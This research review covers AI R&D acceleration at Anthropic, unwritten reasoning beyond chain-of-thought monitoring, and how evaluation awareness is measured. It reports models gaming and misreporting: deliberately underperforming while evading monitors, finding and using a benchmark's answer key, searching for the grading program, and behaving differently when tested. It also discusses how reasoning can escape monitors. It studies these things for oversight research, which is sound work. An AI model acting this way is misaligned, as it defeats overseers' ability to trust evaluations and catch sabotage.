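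This is good evidence against a single jump with no change in growth. It is weaker evidence against Ord's position that there was both a jump and a modest acceleration. As thezvi points out, someone who looked only at public models could still see a step at Mythos with little change in the trend afterwards. The case for continuing acceleration therefore depends heavily on a few models that outsiders can't test.

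METR repeated its analysis with different statistical methods and benchmarks, and with some models left out. Rodriguez reports that almost every version still showed progress at about twice the old rate. These checks would miss a bias that affects most of the data, such as one caused by training on tasks that resemble the tests.

METR acknowledged that the index mostly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check. If AI companies have become especially good at training models on such tasks, performance on messier work may have improved less. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would inflate the ratio without any recent change. If a normal pace for those years was 1.3 times Anthropic's actual pace, a ratio of 1.9 falls to about 1.5.

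Comparing Anthropic with its competitors makes its acceleration look smaller. METR suggested that the company may have been catching up, or that it had previously tuned its models less closely to the tests than its rivals had. Either would raise Anthropic's slope even if AI contributed nothing. The economist Karthik Tadepalli looked into this with public data, expecting to weaken METR's finding, but was convinced by it.

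The index could also understate progress. Scores on mathematics benchmarks have not accelerated much, yet models have begun to solve mathematical problems that had been open for decades. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported METR's tests of public models and concluded that the capabilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

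Using revenue to measure messy, real-world work can mislead in another way. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing about 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic's about 10 times. Combined growth therefore speeds up as Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total, even if neither company accelerates. For example, if one company grows 3.5 times a year and another, which starts with a tenth of the combined revenue, grows 10 times a year, the total grows about 4.2 times in the first year and 5.1 times in the second.

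### What the redactions hide

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

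The published index result supports the claim that progress sped up, and Ord and Tadepalli were able to argue about it. The claim that AI caused most of the increase rests much more on redacted evidence. The public evidence for it is largely the timing, the staff's impressions and Claude's growing role. The acceleration seems to have begun around October 2025, about when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. That timing is consistent with an effect of AI, but also with a larger training run or a new research method in the same months. Rodriguez reports that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but, in METR's view, could not explain why it lasted.

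Even the complete evidence was inconclusive. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them. METR found no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was helping. METR takes no payment from AI companies but gets free use of their models, according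 to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

METR's finding is more convincing because it contradicted what some well-informed people had expected. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had predicted an acceleration of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. After reading the report, he said he had been seriously wrong, but his change of mind isn't separate evidence because he was responding to METR's work.

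### A threshold inside the margin of error

Anthropic's published estimates stayed just below its own threshold for months. Its August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers from that time. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put it at a factor of at least 1.5.

All these figures are compatible, but they give quite different impressions. The estimate of 1.97 was barely below 2, and the later interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so it would have been more informative to report that the company could not tell whether it had crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. However, it thought the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold, and it found that the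 public risk report had understated the acceleration overall.

Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since acknowledged, in a filing for its stock market listing, that it crossed the threshold. The company based this on the current pace and on what it expected from its next models. Crossing the threshold does not require AI to have caused all of the increase, so the filing does not establish what caused it either.

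### Separating AI from the other causes

Anthropic could test AI's contribution more directly by giving each new internal model to randomly chosen research teams a few weeks before the others. If those teams reached their next improvements in training efficiency sooner, a larger training run or a change in the benchmarks could not explain the difference. The comparison would probably understate the benefit, because teams share code and ideas. The teams that had to wait would also miss several weeks of faster work, which could set Anthropic back against its competitors.

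The next year of scores will help even without an experiment. If progress continues at 1.9 times the old trend of 13.6 points a year, Anthropic's best model should gain about 26 points between October 2026 and October 2027. At Ord's 1.4 times, it should gain about 19. A gain close to 14 would suggest that the acceleration was temporary. A large training run or a period of catching up could explain that more easily than AI that keeps getting better at research. The calculation would need the same version of the index throughout, new benchmarks that overlap the old ones, and scores for Anthropic's unreleased models.

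## Reasoning without written steps

The models with the highest scores on capability indices usually write a long chain of thought before they answer. Overseers read it for signs that a model is planning to cheat or do harm, but they learn less if the model can do much of its planning before it writes anything. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected.

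The target capability here is how much reasoning a model can do before it writes. Evaluators estimate it by making a model answer hard questions immediately and counting the correct answers. These scores rose gradually for years and then jumped with Astra in September 2026. A model might also score higher because it has memorized the answers or because the test gives it more text to compute on.

### A single forward pass

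A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it runs the text so far through a stack of layers, from bottom to top, in a *forward pass*. A layer can work on every part of the text in parallel, but it can use only what the layers below it have computed. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that a standard model can get a result from its upper layers back to its lower ones only by writing it down and reading it on the next pass.

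Suppose someone asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals Mozart's age at death. A model that can write before answering can put down "35" and then recall that element 35 is bromine. If it must answer immediately, it has to recall the age early enough to have layers left for recalling the element. Each further step uses more layers, so any model that cannot write should fail on a question with enough steps.

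A correct immediate answer is evidence of unwritten reasoning, but only a proxy for it. Answering a quiz question is quite different from what overseers worry about, such as a model working out how to sabotage a program while it writes about something else.

### From accuracy to minutes

In December 2025 Ryan Greenblatt tested Claude Opus 4.5, without written reasoning, on about 900 mostly easy competition mathematics problems. He estimated a 50% time horizon of about 3.5 minutes. This figure relies on Opus 4.5's own estimates of how long each problem would take a typical qualifier for the AIME, an American contest for strong high-school students.

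If those estimates are all too long by the same proportion, the horizon's growth from one model to the next is unaffected. Errors that vary with difficulty can distort that growth. For example, if the estimates are right for easy problems but too long for hard ones, the horizon will seem to grow faster than it did as models move on to harder problems.

A larger study followed in June 2026. In *Think Fast: Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought), Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their colleagues tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks. The questions covered mathematics, programming, factual knowledge, tool use and safety-related skills such as hiding messages in text. For some benchmarks the researchers had records of how long people took, and for others they ran small trials. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the remaining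 times, guided by examples of real human times.

They then fitted a curve of success against the logarithm of human time. For example, a model that answers 80% of one-minute questions, 50% of three-minute questions and 20% of nine-minute questions has a horizon of three minutes. GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes, with a 95% interval from 50 seconds to just over an hour.

The time horizon without written reasoning doubled every 373 days, while METR's time horizon for software tasks with written reasoning doubled every 182 days. Over two years, these rates give about a fourfold increase without written reasoning and a sixteenfold increase with it. Ward and colleagues say the trends separated after GPT-4 because most of the gains since then have come from written reasoning.

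That explanation is plausible, but the difference between the trends is less certain than it looks from the two figures. The interval for the slower trend runs from 167 to 691 days, which includes 182. Using only questions with measured human times gives a similar doubling time of 349 days, but with a wider interval of 166 to 1,883 days.

Results for separate subjects help narrow down the causes. Doubling times ranged from 246 to 387 days, so horizons grew by a factor of 2.8 a year in the fastest subject and 1.9 in the slowest. Better factual recall or greater willingness to follow an instruction to answer at once could have produced growth in every subject, but leaked mathematics problems could not.

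### A scale without human times

Ward and colleagues also measured difficulty without relying on how long humans take. They had OpenAI's older model o3-mini attempt each question eight times with written reasoning, and defined the question's difficulty as the fewest reasoning tokens used in any successful attempt. The *reasoning token horizon* is the difficulty at which a model answering immediately succeeds half the time. This horizon was about 1,500 tokens for GPT-5.5 and had doubled every 437 days (interval 341 to 571).

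This removes the guesswork about human times but adds other errors. The researchers dropped questions that o3-mini never solved, so some of the hardest are missing. They also did not allow for error in the token counts, so the interval is probably too narrow. The slower growth is compatible with the result in minutes, since the two rates match if a question that takes a person twice as long needs only about 81% more tokens.

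The two horizons use the same right and wrong answers and differ only in how they rate the difficulty of the questions, so both would rise if GPT-5.5 had memorized some answers. Their agreement is good evidence that errors in the human times did not create the trend, but it does not show how the model found its answers.

### Astra outgrows the test

In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reported Astra's results on 37 of the benchmarks. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, while GPT-5.5 did so on four. Because the benchmarks contain so few questions that Astra can't answer, the estimated time horizon depends heavily on how the analyst accounts for the missing harder ones.

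| Short-answer benchmarks in the calculation | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| All 31 | 2.5 hours |
| All 31, plus ten imaginary ones lasting 2 to 96 hours, with a score of zero on each | 19 minutes |
| Only those where Astra's success still varied between questions | 9 minutes |

The post's overall guess is between 8 minutes and an hour, most likely 15 to 40 minutes. It also cites the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of 30 minutes for mathematics alone. But the guess depends on the imaginary zeros. Astra might solve some two-hour problems without written steps, in which case the 19-minute estimate would be too low.

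Horizons on single benchmarks ranged from 15 seconds for KenKen, a number puzzle, to 2.6 hours for a sabotage-detection test. A pooled horizon therefore depends a good deal on which benchmarks the evaluator included.

Accuracy on the same questions gives a more reliable comparison. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks and scored 19.5 percentage points higher on average. However, only Astra got a new prompt telling it to recall the answer immediately and give it as the first token, which helped stop it from reasoning in writing. The post's author doubts that this affected the results. Testing GPT-5.5 with the same prompt would be an easy way to find out.

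### Remembered answers and remembered facts

A model that works out its answers rather than recalling them should do worse on harder problems, and Greenblatt used this to look for leaked test items. On several well-known sets of older competition problems, Opus 4.5 got 80–90% right without written steps, and difficulty made no apparent difference, so he rejected those sets. On the problems he kept, accuracy fell smoothly as difficulty rose.

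Rohan Subramani suspected that leaked answers explained Astra's jump, so he wrote new questions that require several facts in sequence. Answering one of them requires identifying the inventor a certain city's airport is named after, counting the letters in the inventor's surname, and naming the element with that atomic number. He made the question longer by describing the city less directly.

| How the question identifies the city | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Attempts per model |
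|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The capital furthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| The same, but with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The same, but with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% | 20 |

Subramani no longer strongly suspects leaks, because the questions were new. Missing knowledge is also unlikely to explain Astra's drop from 62% to 20%. Astra can surely state where Einstein was born, so the extra step probably made the question harder.

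Better recall could still account for part of the gap between the models. Sol scored only 30% on the shortest version, perhaps because it could not retrieve the name of Belgrade's airport quickly enough. An evaluator could check by asking both models for each fact separately, again without written reasoning. If both answered correctly every time, the remaining gap would come from how well they combine the facts. Subramani's study is informal, with 24 prompts, and repeating a prompt 50 times doesn't show how a model would do on other questions.

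On the larger set of benchmarks, Astra generally gained more on reasoning tests than on tests of knowledge, which also suggests that it didn't mainly get better at recalling facts. It went from 1% to 55% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that need little outside knowledge, and from 44% to 100% on a causal reasoning test. It gained only 8 or 9 points on two sets of A-level exam questions and rose from 14% to 24% on crosswords. The exam scores had less room to rise, but the crossword score could have risen much further. Sudoku is an exception to the pattern, as Astra improved by only 6 points.

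### Answer formats and meaningless tokens

The format of a question can also affect the score. A model can guess the answer to a multiple-choice question, so the analysis corrects for chance. Longer answers let a model reason as it writes, for instance in code comments, so the main trend uses short answers. Ward and colleagues found roughly the same doubling time when they added longer ones.

A model that gives a one-word answer can still do extra computation if the question contains more text. When Greenblatt added *filler tokens*, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, after each mathematics problem, Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45% to 51%. Rows of dots, dummy Latin text and repeating the problem worked about as well.

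The model runs its layers at every position in the text, so meaningless filler tokens give it extra places to compute intermediate results. The number of layers doesn't change, so the longest possible sequence of steps stays about the same. Greenblatt found that adding filler made a difference, whereas changing how the prompt framed it made almost none. The effect therefore probably didn't arise because the prompt increased the model's effort by saying the filler was there to give it space to work.

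Repeating a problem in the prompt made the time horizon about 1.3 times as long for models that can use repetition. Greenblatt's 3.5-minute figure for Opus 4.5 already includes this gain, because the model solved about half of the three-to-four-minute problems when each appeared five times in the prompt. Without repetition, the figure would be nearer 2.7 minutes.

Reasoning that a model does during filler is still unwritten, so it is part of the capability being measured. Filler distorts a comparison only if one model gets more of it than the other. Without filler, Astra scored 77% on competition mathematics and GPT-5.5 scored 39%. Counting to 500 raised Astra's score to 89%. The same 12-point gain would have raised GPT-5.5's score to 51%, still far below Astra's score without filler. On a set of numerical questions about scheming, however, ten filler tokens lowered Astra's score by 14 points.

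### Reasoning the provider does not show

Evaluators usually reach a commercial model through its developer's servers, which could generate a hidden chain of thought and return only the answer. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens in any of the 71,000 answers from the filler experiments or in Subramani's 540 attempts. This suggests there was no hidden reasoning, but the count comes from OpenAI.

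Astra's mistakes provide a more independent check for hidden writing. Subramani gave it a coded message and an example of how the code worked, and Astra failed all 20 times. Extensive hidden writing should have helped it solve this problem too, at least occasionally, so the test resembles a negative control in epidemiology. A few hidden words are harder to rule out, since they might be enough to connect two facts but not to decode a message.

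An evaluator could also time the replies. If Astra wrote hidden text, harder questions should take longer, even when the prompts are equally long. But a delay would not prove that Astra wrote hidden text, because some models can run their layers more times on difficult tokens. An evaluator who runs an open-weight model on a private computer avoids this problem, because the computer records every token.

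### A limit set by the architecture

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a measure called *opaque serial depth*, which does not depend on test answers. It is the length of the longest chain of computation a model can carry out between one piece of readable text and the next. Calculating it involves breaking the model into small operations and counting those that must happen one after another.

Adding four numbers takes two rounds, since the model can add two pairs at the same time and then add the totals. Adding 1,024 numbers takes ten. Wider layers therefore add little depth, while each extra layer adds its full length. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard model:

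> depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token, and S is the length of the text in tokens. The brackets mean rounding up. A model with 60 layers, 8,192 numbers per token and room for 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 5,160. Doubling the layers doubles the depth, but doubling the numbers per token raises it by less than 5%.

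Depth has grown slowly in models whose designs are public. Sheffield and colleagues found none deeper than 17,000 among those with a readable chain of thought. A model that passed its internal state from step to step without turning it into text could be far deeper, because each step would add the depth of another forward pass.

Depth limits the number of steps a model could carry out in sequence but doesn't show how many it uses for reasoning. If someone replaced all of a trained model's weights with random numbers, its depth would stay the same, but it could no longer reason. Training can also improve a model's unwritten reasoning without changing its depth. Leaked answers and better recall can raise accuracy but don't affect depth, so depth complements accuracy well.

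The result depends on which text counts as readable. DiffusionGemma drafts a block of text and revises it over several rounds. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), its depth is 1.1 times that of the matching standard model if its intermediate drafts are readable, and 28.6 times if they are not. Sheffield and colleagues decide what counts as readable using a rule based on how the developer built and trained the model. The rule treats an ordinary chain of thought as readable even if training has made it garbled, so a low depth does not guarantee that an overseer can follow the text.

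### Did a new design cause Astra's gain?

News reports suggest that Astra is a *looped transformer*, which runs the same layers several times before it writes each token. If so, a gain in its unwritten reasoning would be real, unlike an apparent gain from leaked answers. The cause would still matter for forecasting, because adding a loop may be easier than training a deeper model.

OpenAI's chief scientist said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. But Sheffield and colleagues think that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were. In standard models, even a doubling would be equivalent to years of growth.

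Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, considers looping a tiny change to the architecture and disputes that it necessarily hides reasoning. His view has some support, since 60 layers run twice can have about the same depth as 120 layers run once. But Subramani suggests that looping may help more than the depth figure implies, because a result from the upper layers can return to the lower ones, giving the model another chance to look up a fact it needs. He estimates that Astra can connect four or five facts without writing out steps, compared with two or three for Sol. That would fit a rough doubling of depth, but his counts are too approximate to support a more precise conclusion.

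OpenAI attributes the improvement to a more intelligent model rather than to looping, according to Subramani. He finds this unsatisfying because it doesn't explain how the model can carry out more steps before it writes. OpenAI could be right, since better training might teach a model to use the same layers more fully. But nothing published so far tests that explanation against looping.

### What the evidence says about unwritten reasoning

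Astra can probably do more reasoning without writing than earlier OpenAI models. Leaked answers can't easily explain its success on new questions, better recall doesn't fit its large gains on visual puzzles, and the known benefit of filler is too small to explain the improvement. The increase in its time horizon, in minutes, is much less certain. Ward and colleagues had expected the horizon to reach about 7 minutes by 2028. Astra may already have passed that, but the test has too few long questions to measure by how much.

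Accuracy on immediate answers gives a rough lower limit on unwritten reasoning, provided the evaluator has ruled out memorised answers. Ward and colleagues note that short answers are an unfamiliar format for models that normally reason in writing, and that better prompts might reveal more ability. The model's depth gives an upper limit on sequential steps. The two limits can't form a range like the 4 to 10 points in the earlier index example, because the lower limit is in minutes of human work and the upper is in elementary operations, with no known way to convert between them.

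A horizon of 30 minutes would not mean that Astra can plan for half an hour without writing. It fails multi-step questions that a person who knew the facts could answer in under two minutes. Ward and colleagues think that even three minutes might be enough for a single decision, such as whether to follow an instruction, but probably not for a long-term plan to gain power. How much an overseer should worry therefore depends on which tasks a model can do without writing, and few tasks in the benchmarks resemble such planning.

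OpenAI could test the effect of looping by running Astra with fewer loops on Subramani's questions and on each of the facts they require. If accuracy fell sharply on the long questions but stayed high on the single facts, the extra loops would account for much of Astra's accuracy on the long questions. If accuracy fell on both, the result would be harder to interpret, because a model trained with a certain number of loops may generally work badly with fewer.

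## Models that mention being tested more or less often

Recognising a test takes much less reasoning than planning sabotage, so a model may do it without writing anything down. Researchers call this ability *evaluation awareness*. It can make every other measure of a model unreliable, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or do badly on purpose. Recognising a test can also help a model score higher. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident that Anthropic published in March 2026. While taking BrowseComp, a benchmark of web research, Claude Opus 4.6 guessed from the oddly specific questions which benchmark it was facing, found the answer key and used it.

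The target capability is recognising a test. The usual proxy is how often a model's chain of thought mentions that it may be in one, which evaluators count by having another language model read the text. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) stresses that recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it are separate. A count of mentions does not measure how often the model recognises a test or acts on that recognition.

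### What can change the number of mentions

If we ignore false alarms, in which a model mistakes a real request for a test, then:

> rate of mentions = share of tests the model recognises × share of recognised tests it mentions

The two shares can move in opposite directions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) reports figures from the UK AI Security Institute for two successive Claude models. When the institute asked after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. The rate at which the models raised the subject themselves fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. If the answers measure recognition, it more than tripled, while the share of recognised tests that the models mentioned fell from about 88% to about 5%. Counting only mentions would have suggested that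 recognition fell by about four fifths.

A model may recognise more tests because it has become better at spotting them or because the tests look more artificial. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the testing organisation Apollo Research, gives an example of the second cause in his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. One scenario mentioned the successor to a model in OpenAI's o4-mini series, but the model did not treat anything named o4 or o5 as real, so Apollo had to rewrite the scenario. Models are also often wrong about the current date. The same test can therefore look more artificial to one model than to another.

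A test's instructions also affect how often a model mentions being tested. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* surveyed open-weight models and found that awareness depended on how plausible the task was, not how realistic the scenario was. Removing instructions that told a model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated awareness, even in capable models. When the tests have changed, running the older model on the new tests shows how much of a rise in mentions is due to that change.

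Training can also change how often a model mentions the tests it recognises. Donnelly and colleagues first trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, on invented documents about a family of models that print the symbol § in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it on examples of reasoning from which another model had deleted every remark about tests. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the share of answers in which the model's reasoning mentioned being tested fell from 34.5% to 17%, yet the trained model printed § on 99.7% of the questions.

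The last cause is the amount of reasoning available to read. A model that writes less has fewer chances to mention a test, and a company that shows only a summary of the reasoning may leave the mention out. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, tested the open-weight model Olmo3-32B after each stage of its training. Between the last two stages, the share of answers with at least a weak sign of awareness rose from 3.8% to 6.1%, but the model's activations distinguished tests from real conversations about as well as before. The last stage trains the model further in reasoning. If that made its reasoning longer, the added length may explain the increase better than improved recognition of tests.

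### Rises during training

Apollo first saw a model mention being tested without prompting in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases. The largest rise Hobbhahn describes was in an OpenAI model that Apollo studied at two points in one long run of *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for successful answers. The model mentioned evaluation 2% of the time at the early checkpoint and 20.6% at the late one.

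This does not show that recognition rose tenfold. Ignoring false alarms, the late checkpoint recognised at least 20.6% of the tests, but the early one may have recognised anywhere from 2% to all of them. The late checkpoint's actions are better evidence that something besides its wording had changed. It regularly searched its files for the program that would grade it, and it reasoned about what the dataset rewarded.

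Other training produced similar rises in how often models mentioned being tested. Safety training at least doubled o3's mentions. In another short run, mentions rose even though the researchers had removed every training example that mentioned evaluation. Hobbhahn believes the rise in Claude Sonnet 4.5 came mostly from the stage of training that shapes a model's values and conduct. He also quotes the Claude Opus 4.5 system card, which reports that mentions rose during training to about Sonnet 4.5's level despite a different procedure.

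He concludes that developers should expect the effect whenever they use reinforcement learning. The remarks became more common in models from two companies, under several procedures, so a single company's mistake is unlikely to explain the rise. Anthropic also probably didn't reward Opus 4.5 directly for the remarks, since it states that it does not train on the model's chain of thought. Training could still encourage the remarks indirectly if thinking about the grader led to answers that earned higher rewards.

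Apollo and OpenAI also tested whether the remarks affect behaviour. The model took more covert actions when they deleted reasoning about evaluation from its chain of thought and let it continue, and fewer when they inserted such reasoning from another transcript. This result may not hold for every model, as Donnelly and colleagues cite a study of open-weight models in which the same kind of editing had at most small effects. The model may also still recognise the test after a remark is deleted.

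### Behaviour that changes without a mention

Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, studied whether models still behave differently in tests when their reasoning doesn't mention evaluation. They used models with a harmless trained habit of adding type hints (notes stating what kind of data a function expects) to Python code more often in tests than in real use. They regenerated parts of the models' reasoning until a detector found no mention of evaluation, then compared the code from matched test and real-use prompts.

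The main model, a version of Nemotron, still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in tests, and a smaller Qwen3.5 model used them 65.3 points more often. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed both gaps. The gaps are a poor guide to ordinary models, because their size depends on how strongly the training instilled the habit. The experiment shows that a model's behaviour can depend on recognising a test it never mentions, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in models without such training.

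*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reached a similar result by altering a specially trained model's activations. Pushing the model towards treating its situation as a test made it act more as if it were being tested, but it didn't mention the test proportionally more often. The study also found that mentioning the test strengthened the change in behaviour. If a model mentions tests less often, it could therefore respond to them somewhat less strongly, even if it recognises as many as before.

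### Asking a model to identify tests

The simplest alternative to counting mentions is to show a model some transcripts and ask which came from tests. Researchers usually report the result as an AUC, the chance that the model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which the best models reached about 0.83, compared with about 0.92 for people.

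Asking a model whether it was being tested measures what it can work out once the question is raised, which may be more than it recognised while doing the task. The result also depends on the model answering honestly. The rise from 12.5% to 45.5% between the two Claude models could be partly because Opus 4.6 is better at reviewing a finished conversation. Stopping the conversation at several points and asking each time would at least remove clues that came later.

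In a less direct check, Anthropic had Opus 4.5 continue test transcripts by writing the user's next message instead of its own. The messages it wrote sometimes included "this is a test", and in rare cases it produced instructions for grading the transcript. This is good evidence that the model associated such transcripts with testing, but it doesn't show that the association affected the model's answers.

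### Comparing test-like and real-looking settings

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose measuring the effect on behaviour instead. An evaluator gives the model the same tasks in two kinds of setting and subtracts:

> difference = average score in test-like settings − average score in real-looking settings

They prove that an average over test-like and real-looking settings cannot reveal how much a model's behavior differs between them. Suppose one model always behaves well in test-like settings and never in real-looking ones, while another behaves well half the time in both. With equal numbers of each setting, both models average 50%, but the gap between settings is 100 percentage points for the first model and zero for the second. Running more tests would not help unless the evaluator scored the two settings separately.

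Whether a test result is reassuring depends on whether the model behaves better or worse in tests than in real use. In an example from the paper, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and the acceptable limit in real use is 10%. If other evidence shows that scheming is 20 percentage points less common in test-like settings, the rate in real use is 25%, well over the limit.

A matched comparison misses recognition that doesn't affect behaviour, and it can also show a difference that recognition didn't cause. The UK AI Security Institute found that flattery of the user differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the user's message was a question. Rewriting a test to look real changes many such details at once. Some tasks, such as competition problems, rarely occur outside tests, so there is no natural way to make them look real.

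Changes over time are even harder to interpret. If the difference shrinks from one model to the next, being tested may have less effect on the newer model's behavior, or the newer model may have started to recognize the realistic settings as tests too. Using records of real customer requests for the comparison would make the second explanation less likely.

### Probes and the format of a test

A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. Heidari and colleagues built theirs from 16 pairs of short prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. Subtracting the activations and averaging the results gives a direction:

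> direction = average of (activations for "real user" − activations for "AI evaluator")

The probe scores a new prompt by how far the model's activations lie along that direction. In all six open-weight models, the probe at the best layer distinguished honesty tests from real conversations with an AUC above 0.7.

The score barely predicted which answers would mention evaluation. The correlation stayed below 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no better than for random directions. It was low partly because mentions are rare. If 6% of answers mention evaluation, even a probe that ranked all of those above the rest would reach a correlation of only about 0.41. For the model with the fewest mentions, 0.17% of answers, the maximum is about 0.07. The low correlations are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that recognition and mentions are unrelated.

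A bigger doubt is whether probes detect recognition at all. Tests tend to have a fixed layout, such as a question with four lettered options, and real requests rarely do. Devbunova trained one probe in the usual way, on benchmark questions and casual user requests. She trained a second on a balanced set that also included casual test prompts and user requests rewritten as benchmark questions. Each figure shows the share of prompts that a probe classified as tests:

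| Prompts | Usual training | Balanced training |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual test prompts | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Casual user requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned to detect the layout. If evaluators changed the layout of their tests between two models, such a probe would show a change in awareness even if there was none. The balanced probe did much better, but its test used new prompts from the same four collections, and all the casual test prompts came from one set of dialogues, so it may have learned to identify the collections. Devbunova also tested only one model, with 8 billion parameters.

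A probe that responds to layout isn't always wrong, since the model may also recognise tests by their layout. To tell whether a probe detects the model's conclusion that it is being tested or only the clue, an evaluator needs independent evidence of what the model concluded. Donnelly and colleagues used their § symbol as that evidence. On four sets of prompts, they tried to predict from earlier activations whether the symbol would appear, using methods built on the original model.

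The best of ten probes had a median AUC of 0.66. The Jacobian Lens, which estimates which words an activation makes more likely, reached 0.72. An *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, reached 0.63. Some of the highest scores came from a shortcut, because on one benchmark the prompt's first word almost determined whether the symbol would appear. Montoya and colleagues had more success, with AUCs of 0.81 and 0.71, but their models responded to tests with a coding-style habit.

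The symbol is itself an imperfect measure. Even when Donnelly and colleagues told the model that it was under evaluation, it left the symbol out of 12% to 38% of its answers on these four sets. Some of the apparent errors may therefore come from the symbol rather than the detectors. The result is still a reason not to trust a probe that nobody has checked on the model in question.

### Steering away from awareness

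*Steering* adds a direction to a model's activations, or subtracts it, while the model writes. It can show whether the direction influences what the model does, whereas a probe can show only that activations correlate with tests. Heidari and colleagues raised models' mention scores, on a scale from 0 to 3, by steering towards the test side of their direction. The largest increase for each model ranged from 0.2 to 1.5 points.

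Anthropic's researchers steered Sonnet 4.5 away from features that had become more prominent during training, such as one for fake or suspicious content. According to Hobbhahn, the model then mentioned being evaluated much less and misbehaved more. We would expect this if the model had been behaving well partly because it recognised the tests. But disturbing a model's activations can change its behaviour regardless of what the steered features represent.

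For Opus 4.5, Anthropic therefore also steered with random features as a negative control. In automated behavioural audits, steering away from awareness of being tested usually reduced mentions of testing and modestly increased misbehaviour. Random features had similar but weaker effects, so part of the increase in misbehaviour came from the disturbance caused by steering itself.

The other tests gave mixed results. Steering changed nothing in two scenarios about sabotage and framing someone for a crime. In a blackmail scenario, misbehaviour rose slightly with some of the awareness directions but not with random ones, which is the clearest sign of a real effect. In tests of flattery and of cooperation with deception, some awareness directions made the model behave worse, others made it behave better, and random features sometimes had equally large effects. Anthropic concluded that awareness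 probably didn't severely affect those two tests.

Anthropic also used steering to look for deliberate underperformance. It steered Opus 4.5 away from both test awareness and refusal on LAB-Bench biology questions, and the scores did not change significantly. If the steering reduced test awareness, this is some evidence that recognising a test had not led the model to withhold biological knowledge.

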